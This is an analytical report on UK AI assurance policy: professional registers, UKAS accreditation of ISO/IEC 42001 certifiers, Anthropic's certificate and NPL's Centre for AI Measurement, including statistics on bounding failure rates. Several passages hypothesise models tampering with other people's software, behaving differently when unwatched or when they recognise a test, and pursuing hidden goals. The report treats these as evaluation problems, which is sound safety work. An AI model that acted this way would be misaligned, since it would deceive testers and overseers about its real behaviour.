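The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard for Professional Competence & Commitment* (2023) describes a two-layer system. The Council writes the standard and keeps the register, and it licenses other organisations to assess their own members. When a security tester applies to register, experienced people at a licensed body review evidence of her work in five areas: knowledge and experience, communication, integrity, professional commitment, and leadership and mentoring. If they recommend her, the Council registers her under a title and a specialism. Every three years she must show that she is still competent, and the Council can remove her for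 breaching its code of ethics. teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*, an article by the Council's chief executive, lists four titles, from Associate to Chartered. Associates must complete 75 hours of professional development over three years.

An AI version could work in much the same way. A new council would write the standard, bodies such as BCS would assess people under licence, and buyers would consult a single register. The specialisms would need care, because buyers could not tell from a single title of "AI auditor" whether someone audits governance or tests models. The cyber register separates audit and assurance from security testing, and an AI register could make a similar division.

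Joining the cyber register is voluntary, so the government has tried to create demand for it. In the *Statement from HM Government on the adoption of UK Cyber Security Council* (2024), ministers promised to match government security careers to the Council's titles by 2025 and to let departments ask that contractors' staff hold those titles. Regulators of critical infrastructure agreed to promote the standards in their industries. The 2025 roadmap contained no comparable promise for AI assurers.

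Even with this help, growth has been slow. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 new registrations in the year, up from 231 but below forecast. Most people registered through pilots, by becoming assessors or through government-funded routes. Licensed bodies had too few assessors, and concerns about the quality of assessors and assessments led the Council to plan a full review. DSIT provided most of the Council's £1.5 million income and is now reducing its grant each year. The auditors warned of a material uncertainty over whether the Council could keep going if its commercial income did not grow as planned.

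By spring 2026 the register had just over 1,000 people on it. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates the cyber security workforce at about 143,000, so roughly 0.7% had registered. That share may well rise, since the first chartered titles date only from late 2023, according to ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* But if the same proportion of Britain's 12,572 AI assurance workers registered, the new profession would have about 90 members. It would also have more trouble finding assessors, because peer assessment requires people whose competence everyone already accepts.

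DSIT described the Council's model in the roadmap but gave no figures on take-up, though as the main funder it was well placed to know them.

### What practitioners told "Going pro?"

Eight weeks before the roadmap appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, published *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the same question. It draws on interviews, held between November 2024 and February 2025, with 15 practitioners and experts, including auditors, model evaluators, people from standards bodies and training providers. The named interviewees include the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which train and certify AI auditors, and the head of policy at METR, which tests frontier models. The group was small and many of its members had a stake in the answer, with many suggesting their own organisation when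 asked who should certify assurers.

The interviewees agreed that the purpose of assurance is to test claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, but disagreed about which activities it includes. Most thought the work required technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, and that hardly anybody was expert in all three. They preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

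Interviewees wanted standards but worried about bad ones. Several pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which requires a bias audit based on the ratio between groups' success rates. This ratio, also used in the four-fifths rule, does not measure whether the software can pick good candidates. Some interviewees thought an imperfect rule was still a start, while others feared it would turn assurance into box-ticking. They had a similar complaint about ISO/IEC 42001, which one auditor said a company could satisfy with very little effort or an enormous amount.

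Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but Groves and colleagues concluded that it was "not a silver bullet". Clients may be unable to tell whether a certificate is rigorous. Experienced assurers with plenty of work may not bother to get one, so holding one could become a sign of inexperience. Certificates also go out of date, especially for frontier models. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, an assessor who qualified on chatbots would have to relearn most of the job to test agents, and a check every three years would come too late.

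The interviewees named regulation and market demand well ahead of personal ethics as things that would make a profession grow. One wanted mandatory annual audits from 2027, with the time until then used to build up the profession. Most interviewees doubted that governments would regulate, given the political mood. The authors also noted evidence that demand for third-party assurance had lagged behind supply.

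Groves and colleagues made seven recommendations. The table compares them with what DSIT proposed in September.

| Recommendation in *Going pro?* | Response in the 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|
| Clarify which skills all assurers need and which depend on the sector or system | Largely taken up, through the skills framework |
| Certify people in modular tracks | Partly: auditing would be one specialism among several |
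| Promote skills training through national programmes | Put off until after the skills framework |
| Write general standards and also specific ones for types of system and use | No new action |
| Encourage adoption throughout the supply chain, including by organisations that use AI | Possible pilots through the fund, but no purchasing rules or subsidies for buyers |
| Show how assurance serves clients' business and public accountability | Mostly the business case |
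| Build professional norms and an ethical culture | Taken up, through the voluntary code of ethics |

The study may explain little of the overlap, since DSIT was consulting many of the same kinds of people. The gaps are more informative. DSIT adopted the recommendations that a committee of willing organisations could carry out by agreement. It did much less about standards and demand, although the interviewees had said a profession would depend on both.

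### People before methods

The main objection to DSIT's choice is that Britain would be giving people credentials before anyone has agreed how they should do the work. DSIT rejected process certification partly because a certified method would suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certifying people creates the same false impression, because a company that hires a registered AI auditor will reasonably assume that there is an established way to audit AI.

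The UK government planned to develop the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs first, and to introduce a credential only afterwards, starting with the most mature branch of the work. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks DSIT was about to award professional titles. There is also a good reason to begin with people, though DSIT did not spell it out. They can learn new methods, whereas a certificate for an old method becomes obsolete. Knowledge of statistics, independence from the client and the habit of saying what the evidence cannot support will be useful whatever the next models look like.

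The skills framework comes before the standards, but it is hard to say what a tester must be able to do before the test is defined. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that they wanted a credential general enough to survive rapid change and "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all". This looks achievable for governance audits, since the work of checking responsibilities and records changes slowly. It is much harder for tests of frontier models, and Groves and colleagues listed the lack of established evaluation methods for them as an unsolved problem. The fund is the only one of DSIT's four actions that would pay for new methods, and DSIT did not explain how those methods would be added to the skills framework.

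A register would also do little to make audits comparable. The blogger wildandempty, in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, called the roadmap a sensible first step but complained that it lacked a standard set of tests and a common report template. Two registered auditors could run different tests on the same application sorter and give the buyer reports she could not compare. Certifying audit methods would have dealt with this better, but no methods were ready to certify.

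A register lists individuals, so a firm could send a registered auditor who knows the law thoroughly but has no colleague able to test a model. Groves and colleagues noted that a firm seeking accreditation might have to show that its staff together had the full range of skills. Accreditation therefore suits practitioners' stated preference for working in teams, and the register will eventually need something similar.

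## 2024 to 2026: UKAS accreditation and what an AI management certificate shows

In September 2025, DSIT decided that the market was too immature for it to rely on accrediting AI assurance firms. By then, UKAS had spent more than a year preparing to accredit one kind of assurance firm, certification bodies such as BSI that audit companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI became the first to gain accreditation that November, and others have followed. Their certificates are good evidence of how a company runs its AI work, but only weak evidence of what its models do.

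### From UKAS to the certificate

UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists the three standards the scheme uses. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for companies seeking a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for any body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, the environment or AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

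Suppose the vendor of the application-sorting software wants a certificate from BSI. The certificate can carry UKAS's backing only if UKAS has already assessed BSI. UKAS's assessors examine BSI's procedures, its safeguards for impartiality and its auditors' competence, and they watch BSI's staff audit a client. They do not assess the vendor. India's accreditation board, NABCB, does the paperwork part of the same job with a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces the clauses of the two standards for certifiers. British certifiers must meet the same clauses.

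The vendor has to build a management system, as set out in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The vendor decides which risks it is willing to accept, assesses its systems against those criteria, and separately assesses how they could affect individuals and society. It then chooses measures to deal with the risks, called controls, and compares them with the 38 listed in an annex. These include recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The vendor can leave out a listed control if it explains why in a document called the statement of applicability. It also has to audit itself at planned intervals and have its managers review the results.

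BSI must first make sure that the scope defined by the vendor covers all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The vendor therefore shouldn't be able to certify only a well-run department and leave out the one that builds the sorter. BSI also asks whether the vendor wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If BSI concludes that it can't audit the system properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the vendor arranges access. This rule is firmer than any provision on access to information in the 2025 roadmap, though BSI decides what a proper audit needs.

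The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe work and look through records to check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. If the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before every release, an auditor might pick three recent releases and ask for the test results and the name of the person who approved each one. Auditors see only a sample of the evidence, and they have to tell the client so.

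A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor records the requirement and the evidence, but must not suggest a cause or a remedy. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Major nonconformity*, which quotes ISO/IEC 17021-1. One missing bias test would probably be minor, but if the vendor had skipped the test for most releases, the failures together could count as major because they would point to a systemic problem. Before issuing a certificate, BSI must check that the vendor has corrected every major nonconformity and has an acceptable plan for correcting each minor one. If BSI cannot confirm that a major nonconformity has been corrected within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage before recommending a certificate.

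Auditors could record a biased sorter as a nonconformity only if the vendor had failed to meet a requirement, such as its own limit on the difference between men's and women's success rates. If the vendor had set no limit, they could still challenge its risk assessment, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A good auditor could use the word "valid" to object to a thin assessment, but a less demanding one could accept it because the standard contains no threshold for bias.

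Someone at BSI who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. The certificate normally runs for three years. BSI returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system but must include complaints, recent changes and progress on earlier nonconformities. A recertification audit follows in the third year. BSI must suspend the certificate if the vendor persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the audits.

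Anyone can ask BSI whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers. The audit report is normally confidential, so an employer considering the sorter will not learn how many nonconformities the auditors found unless the vendor discloses this. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling, so the vendor can advertise its certified management system but cannot put the certification mark on the sorter.

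### The UKAS pilot

The AI management standard was published on 18 December 2023. UKAS then gave certification bodies until 31 March 2024 to express an interest in accreditation, and warned that those joining a pilot would pay a development fee on top of the usual charges. It also asked how many unaccredited certificates they had already issued, so it evidently expected that some were already selling them.

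*UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), a notice from the measurement and testing trade association BMTA, reported six applicants in July 2024. UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* reported eight, with assessments planned to start that autumn. UKAS was still working out what its own assessors needed to know, and it warned that the timetable could depend on other standards in preparation, including ISO/IEC 42006. In 2025, UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* invited more certifiers to join, with replies due by 30 June.

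ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), a week after that deadline. Until then, certifiers had worked under the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and had defined for themselves what an auditor of AI management should know. The new standard set minimum requirements for auditors: a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and some supervised audits. An audit team must collectively understand machine learning, bias and impact assessment, but an auditor can meet all these requirements without having tested a model.

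The standard normally requires audit team leaders to have experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had led audits of AI management by 2025, leaders may count three information-security audits instead for up to two years after the standard's year of publication. Some of the first certificates may therefore come from teams whose leaders gained their experience in information security. That experience would prepare them to examine records and responsibilities, but not to judge whether a developer's tests of its model are adequate.

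ISO/IEC 42006 also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the audits inspections or assessments. A firm that sells both advice and certification would have to choose one or the other for each client.

In September 2025 UKAS named seven certification bodies that were close to completing the process: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK. Another 12 were working through their applications. UKAS assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS presented the project as a contribution to the roadmap the government published that month.

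UKAS granted the first accreditation to BSI, which announced it in November 2025. BSI also holds accreditation for the same work from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. At least three of the seven therefore held UKAS accreditation by late 2026. UKAS has since closed the pilot and handed assessments to its ordinary operations team. It still accepts applications, and its online directory lists the bodies currently accredited.

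The pilot took about twenty months from the first call for interest to the first accreditation, which is respectable given that the main rules for auditors came out partway through. By accrediting a single activity, UKAS also avoided DSIT's problem of writing requirements to fit every kind of assurance firm. But a small firm specialising in bias audits or red teaming gets nothing from the scheme unless it also wants to certify management systems.

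When UKAS accredited BSI, it overstated what ISO/IEC 42001 does, describing it as a framework for governing AI, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles". The standard does not define a safe system, so following it cannot ensure one. UKAS's current page more accurately presents certification as a way to show that an independent body has assessed the company's AI management system. Danny Manimbo, who runs Schellman's AI certification business and so has a commercial interest in promoting the standard, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that it does not regulate AI outputs or prescribe technical approaches.

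### Anthropic's certificate

Several of the largest AI companies now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". It adds that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will always be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its AI management certificate on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman, an American certification body, issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), also American. UKAS was not involved and did not accredit its first AI management certifier until ten months later. This makes little practical difference to a British customer, since accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through international agreements. But it does suggest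 that frontier developers would not have waited for a British scheme before seeking certification.

Schellman also audited Anthropic before ISO/IEC 42006 set minimum requirements for AI auditors. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would run until about January 2028 if Anthropic passes its yearly audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the certification in an entry dated 21 October 2025. That is when the registry created or renewed the entry, and it does not show when Schellman last visited.

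The certificate covers what Anthropic calls "our AI management system". An Anthropic help page lists it among the credentials for the company's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface through which other companies use its models, and sends users of its consumer products to a separate page. The certified system therefore presumably covers the commercial products. To find out whether it also covers the consumer products, or the research and training before a release, a customer would need to read the certificate, which Anthropic offers through its online Trust Center.

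The scope of certification varies between companies, so two can both truthfully advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification when their auditors have looked at very different parts of the business. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* says that its certificate covers named cloud services and that customers who build on them do not become certified by association. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

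The table applies the standard's requirements to Anthropic, on the assumption that the company's statement of applicability includes the relevant controls. A developer of frontier models would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

| Subject | What the certificate supports about Anthropic's management | What it leaves unexamined in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Anthropic has criteria for acceptable risk and a repeatable way of assessing it | Whether the assessment has found the model's real dangers |
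| Testing | It has documented its tests and the criteria for using them | Whether those tests would detect serious misbehaviour |
| Release | It has requirements that a system must meet before deployment | How the model would perform in an outsider's tests |
| Training data | It records how it acquires and prepares data, and sets requirements for quality | What the model has learned from the data |
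| Monitoring | It monitors its systems in use and keeps logs | Whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching |
| Responsibility | Named people have defined duties, and staff can report concerns | What goals, if any, the model pursues |

Readers are most likely to expect too much of the certificate when it comes to testing. Anthropic wrote that the certificate independently validated a framework whose elements include "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The relevant control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define and document its own testing measures and the criteria for using them. The accompanying guidance suggests that the company choose test data that represent the intended use, set acceptable error rates and evaluate the system against its criteria. If the system falls short, the company should reconsider its intended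 use, its performance requirements and how to deal with the effects on people. Reconsidering a performance requirement could mean relaxing it. Schellman could confirm that Anthropic had a testing process and followed it, but the rigour of the tests depends mainly on Anthropic.

An outside check on whether a company follows its own rules is still useful. Suppose a developer's rule is that it will not release a model that tampers with other people's software in more than one of 1,000 simulated tasks. Its testers count five cases, and a manager releases the model without the approval that the procedure requires. An auditor who samples that release should record a nonconformity, and the developer would have to explain the release to someone it does not employ. Without the audit, nobody outside the company could check whether it had followed its rule. But if the developer had set its limit at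 ten cases, it could have released the same model without breaking the rule.

A certificate covers the management system, so it remains in force when the company replaces its models. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since January 2025. It has to tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, but a new model does not necessarily count as one. Two models from the same well-managed process can behave quite differently, so this arrangement suits AI less well than it suits a factory, where the same process tends to produce the same product. A model could also be released and become obsolete between yearly audits.

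### Accrediting people, laboratories and inspectors

UKAS can also accredit work under other international standards, three of which could in principle bring accreditation closer to the models: ISO/IEC 17024 for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies. Of the three, UKAS has so far used only ISO/IEC 17024 for AI.

On 18 August 2026 UKAS extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that certifies professionals in many fields, to cover two AI credentials. One is for people who set up AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, and the other is for people who lead audits of those systems. PECB (2026) described itself as the first body that UKAS had accredited to certify people "implementing and auditing AI systems". That description omits the word "management", but a PECB lead auditor has shown competence in auditing how a company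 manages AI, not in auditing the AI itself.

The accreditation partly fills a gap that the UK government had noted in its roadmap, the lack of AI assurance certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies. PECB's lead auditor credential could also help certifiers, which must show under ISO/IEC 42006 that their auditors hold recognised qualifications. Governance audits now have a system much like the gas trade's, with a published standard, an accredited way to examine the people who audit against it, and accredited firms to employ them.

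UKAS was able to do this because ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, and an examiner could ask candidates what it requires and how to audit it. To certify people who test frontier models, a certifier would first need an agreed description of the job, a list of what a competent tester can do, and an examination that identifies competent testers. The consortium's skills framework is supposed to supply some of this. The certifier would also need to revise the examination often as new testing methods appear.

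Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 would come closest to assessing the AI model itself. An accredited laboratory tests an item using a specified method and reports the result. It has to show that the method measures what it is supposed to measure and evaluate the uncertainty in its results. A medical laboratory, for example, can check its method on samples whose contents it already knows.

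For a frontier model, a method would have to specify the behaviour being tested, the tasks that might bring it out, the number of attempts and the rules for scoring them. The number of attempts matters because a model can respond differently each time to the same task. If a laboratory ran 100 simulated tasks and saw no tampering, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of thumb for zero events in a sample. Over a million such tasks, that could mean as many as 30,000 cases of tampering. The calculation assumes that the simulated tasks resemble real ones and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.

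The standard allows a laboratory to develop its own method, so the industry need not agree on one first. But the laboratory must then validate the method, and nobody has a stock of frontier models with known tendencies to misbehave to check it against. Models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in particular ways could be a substitute. A test that failed to catch them would be inadequate, though one that caught them might still miss faults that arose by accident.

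ISO/IEC's draft technical specification, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, describes approaches that include formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Its guidance on how to carry out the analysis would help a laboratory design a test, but would not provide a ready-made measure of whether a model can be trusted with other people's software. The government's measurement research, which began in 2026, is meant to help with this kind of problem.

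Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 leaves more room for judgement than laboratory testing. An inspector decides whether an item meets detailed requirements, or uses professional judgement to decide whether it meets general ones. This may suit frontier models better, because an experienced evaluator can follow up a suspicious result that no fixed test covers. Inspectors would still need requirements to check the model against. "The model must not alter other people's software without permission" might work as a general requirement, but someone would have to define permission for a model that works unsupervised for days. Accreditors would also want evidence that two competent inspectors who examined the same model would usually reach the same conclusion.

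UKAS has not announced a programme to accredit laboratories or inspection bodies for work on AI models. Its most recent general guidance on AI, *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), introduces two bulletins for accredited bodies that want to use AI in their own work, such as certifiers using it during audits. The bulletins add no accreditation requirements.

If someone develops credible tests, the management certificate could become part of a larger scheme. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a body that certifies AI products can take an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating work. The body could then rely on Schellman's or BSI's audit of the company's procedures and concentrate on the model.

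## January 2026: the innovation fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in the 2025 roadmap could have paid to develop the defensible methods that laboratories need before they can get UKAS accreditation for testing AI models. The UK government wanted the fund to address the risks of "high-capability AI systems", and thought some of the money might also go to pilots with its AI Adoption Hubs. Applications were due to open in spring 2026. DSIT told the UK Parliament that the fund would focus on the eight sectors of the industrial strategy, which include advanced manufacturing, financial services and life sciences.

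DSIT also committed almost the same sum to a single organisation, NPL, the national measurement laboratory. In *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a procurement notice of 7 January, DSIT announced that it would give NPL a contract to set up a centre of that name. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT (£12.6 million with it) and runs from April 2026 to March 2030.

### What was left of the £11 million

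DSIT does not mention the fund in its procurement notices, but most other evidence suggests that the fund paid for the contract. When the government announced the centre on 29 January, NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said it would deliver the fund's objectives. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund, as does Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026).

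The main evidence that the fund and the centre have separate pots of money is a progress report from the same month on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. It lists them as separate items and repeats that the first round would open in spring. This evidence is weak because officials copied the sentences about the first round almost word for word from the September roadmap and may not have checked whether the plan still held.

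If NPL's contract was paid from the innovation fund, £500,000 remained for other recipients. That is about the size of DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, and surprisingly small for a fund that was supposed to have several rounds. If the fund also covered the VAT, the contract exceeded the fund by £1.6 million. Departments can reclaim VAT on some of the services they buy, but DSIT did not publish how it treated the tax here. Some of NPL's money may still reach firms, since one of its tasks is to support industry.

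As far as the public record shows, the fund had not opened a competition by early December 2026, though a small call could have escaped notice. In February a member of the House of Lords asked what ministers were doing to support innovation in AI assurance. The answer of 3 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), mentioned the centre but not the fund. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an OECD analyst's July entry in a catalogue of national policies, listed the fund as active but described the spending in the future tense. The agenda in techUK's *One year on* (2026), for a conference on 28 September, included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". On 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cited the £11 million fund as a current initiative but did not mention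 a funding round or a winner.

Assurance firms could also apply elsewhere. On 31 August the government launched a scheme to buy and test British AI for public services, announced in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) lists security testing for AI agents as one of the first four challenges. The £100 million covers the scheme's whole lifetime, so nobody knows how much will go to testing. But for a firm that tests agents, the scheme may be worth more than the fund would have been, because it offers the prospect of a government customer.

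Two older programmes were less useful to such a firm. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* offered British organisations a share of up to £4.5 million to build test data, but that competition has closed. AISI's 2025 Challenge Fund had £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, as DIGIT reported, but DSIT reserved them for researchers and non-profits.

### A contract without a competition

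DSIT awarded the contract to NPL directly, without a competition. Procurement law allows this where only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons and there is no reasonable alternative. DSIT published a notice that it intended to make a direct award and, 31 minutes later, a notice of its award decision. After a standstill period until 16 January, in which rivals could object, it signed the contract on 21 January.

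The published justification repeats the legal test without giving the technical reasons. An obvious candidate is NPL's status. A country has only one national metrology institute, as NPL's *National metrology institutes in artificial intelligence* points out, and in Britain it is NPL. (Metrology is the science of measurement.) This is a good argument for some of the work and a poor one for the rest, as the four tasks in the contract show:

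- set up a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of testing and evaluation tools for AI
- research good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems
- help industry develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services
- coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners

NPL is unusually well suited to the research on measures. More organisations can help companies bring products to market, and a university, the Alan Turing Institute or a group of firms might have bid for that part if DSIT had offered it separately.

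The centre's modest performance targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet both even if no new test came into use. The targets may be only a contractual minimum, but they give the public little to judge the centre by.

### From April to the November launch

The contract started in April, and in September NPL was still deciding which problems to tackle first. It opened a call for evidence, with a deadline of 9 October, asking developers, assurers, buyers, regulators and researchers what they could not yet test, what was stopping them and where public support would help. Crick notes that the call concentrated on methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure rather than governance. This is a sensible way to begin a four-year programme, though the roadmap gave a date of spring 2026 and NPL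 was still collecting evidence in autumn.

NPL scheduled the centre's official launch for 10 November at its site in Teddington. *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists three programme areas: the science of measuring AI, support for companies that develop and try out assurance methods, and coordination across the field. The agenda included a keynote from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), created in July 2026, and two short talks on measurement protocols, one about moving from general frameworks to specific procedures. NPL also promised guests information about "future funding and support opportunities", but the published programme includes no grant round, amount or opening date.

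The three areas largely overlap with the contract, but the launch page does not repeat the contract's focus on highly capable systems. This may just be a matter of presentation, or it could mean that the centre will spend much of its time on factories, hospitals and banks, where NPL has long-standing customers and the government wants faster adoption of AI.

### What a measurement laboratory adds

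NPL's ordinary work depends on traceability, which means linking a measurement to a national standard through a chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. For example, an inspector checks a butcher's scale against a weight that a laboratory has checked against a more accurate one. AI trustworthiness has no standard unit to which measurements could be traced, and NPL would be foolish to promise one. Other parts of its discipline apply better to AI.

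Metrologists begin by defining exactly what they are measuring, because a term like "tampering rate" can refer to several different numbers. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a model that works on software tampers with other people's code. It gives the model 100 tasks, runs each three times, and finds that three of the tasks each have one run with tampering. The model has tampered in 1% of runs but on 3% of tasks, and the vendor could truthfully advertise the lower figure. The laboratory also has to decide whether to count attempts that a security control blocks.

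Repeatability is how closely a laboratory's results agree when it repeats a measurement under the same conditions. A language model's output can vary from run to run, and the company can update the model without renaming it. A tester therefore has to record the version, the settings, the instructions and the tools the model could use.

A harder test is for two laboratories to measure the same item separately and check whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties. If the results disagree, at least one laboratory has missed a source of error. National institutes routinely make these comparisons with physical standards, but AI testers have no established equivalent.

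A stated uncertainty gives the range in which the true value plausibly lies. If one vendor reports a failure rate of 1% and another reports 2%, buyers cannot tell which product is better without knowing how many runs each figure is based on. Crick writes that buyers also need to know the test conditions and how far the results apply to their own setting.

NPL had worked on AI before it won the contract. Its facial recognition tests for the police measure differences in accuracy between demographic groups. An NPL report, *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), argued that testers should examine trustworthiness as well as accuracy and performance. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarised a two-day meeting on AI metrics that the laboratory held in October 2025. This experience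 is relevant, but testing a facial recognition system is easier than testing an agent that works unsupervised, because the tester knows who is in each photograph.

### No failures in 300 runs

The rule of thumb that gave an upper limit of about 3% after 100 clean runs comes from a short calculation. Suppose a laboratory instead runs a model 300 times on simulated software tasks and never sees it tamper. If the model tampers with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the laboratory sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for *p*:

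(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which depends on what one believed before the test. But someone who initially treated every possible rate as equally likely would get almost the same number.

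Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and getting it down to 0.01% takes about 30,000. One failure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound for those runs to about 1.6%.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the easiest to get wrong is that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs were 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the model either always tampers on a given task or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the laboratory has 30 independent observations and its upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

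The test tasks must resemble the model's real work, and the model must behave the same way in the test as it does in use. More runs on easy tasks would not show how the model performs on difficult ones.

If the scorer notices only half of all tampering, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 2%. The laboratory also has to report every batch of runs, because a company whose model tampers 1% of the time could otherwise repeat the whole test 20 times, expect about one clean batch and publish only that one.

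### How two laboratories could disagree

Chance alone can produce results that look contradictory. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a laboratory doing 300 runs has about a 22% chance of seeing no failures and about a 19% chance of seeing three or more. One laboratory could report no failures and another a 1% failure rate, and both could have reported their results accurately. If they stated their uncertainties, a reader would see that the results were compatible.

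If the second laboratory sees nine failures and both laboratories are measuring the same rate, the chance that all nine would fall in the second's runs is 1 in 512. Luck is a poor explanation, so the laboratories are probably measuring different things. One may have used short tasks and the other long ones, which give the model more opportunities to take a shortcut. One may have counted blocked attempts. They may have tested different versions of the model or given it different instructions.

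The two laboratories can find out why their results differ by swapping materials. First, each rescores the other's records, which shows whether they are applying the same definition of tampering. Then each runs the other's tasks on the same version of the model with the same settings. If the laboratory that found no failures now sees them, the tasks explain the gap. If it still sees none, the gap comes from something in the equipment or the procedure. Customers are unlikely to pay for such tedious work, and organising it is probably the most useful thing a national centre could do.

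None of this would make the two sets of tasks equally relevant to a particular buyer. Laboratories can agree closely on a measurement even if it doesn't predict how a system performs in real use.

### One centre or many grants

The economic case for a centre is that a good measurement method benefits people who did not pay for it. A firm helps its competitors if it publishes its method, but nobody else can check its results if it keeps the method secret. Shared tools can also make it cheaper to enter the market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make this argument for Inspect, the free evaluation software that AISI maintains and that institutes in several other countries use.

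The Royal Statistical Society (2024) wanted AISI to build a unit of statisticians and data scientists for AI, similar to the NHS's Health Technology Assessment programme. The society recalled that in the early 1990s Britain was paying for many health trials without a clear centre of expertise on how to evaluate the evidence. The NHS set up the programme in 1993, and the society calls it a massive success. But the programme also commissions studies from research teams around the country, so it is a precedent for combining central expertise with funding for outside teams, not for having one institution do most of the work.

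Grants are the better choice when nobody knows which approach will succeed, as in much of frontier testing. At £200,000 each, £11 million would have paid for 55 projects. Most might have produced nothing useful, but a few good tests from small firms could have justified the cost. Grants would also have helped make up for the lack of private investment. However, each team would probably have defined failure in its own way.

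NPL's contract for the centre comes to about £2.6 million a year before VAT, which is not much for research, industrial support and coordination across the whole economy. If NPL picks the wrong problems, there may be no other publicly funded team working on the right ones. NPL also sells testing services, so it could compete with the firms it is supposed to help.

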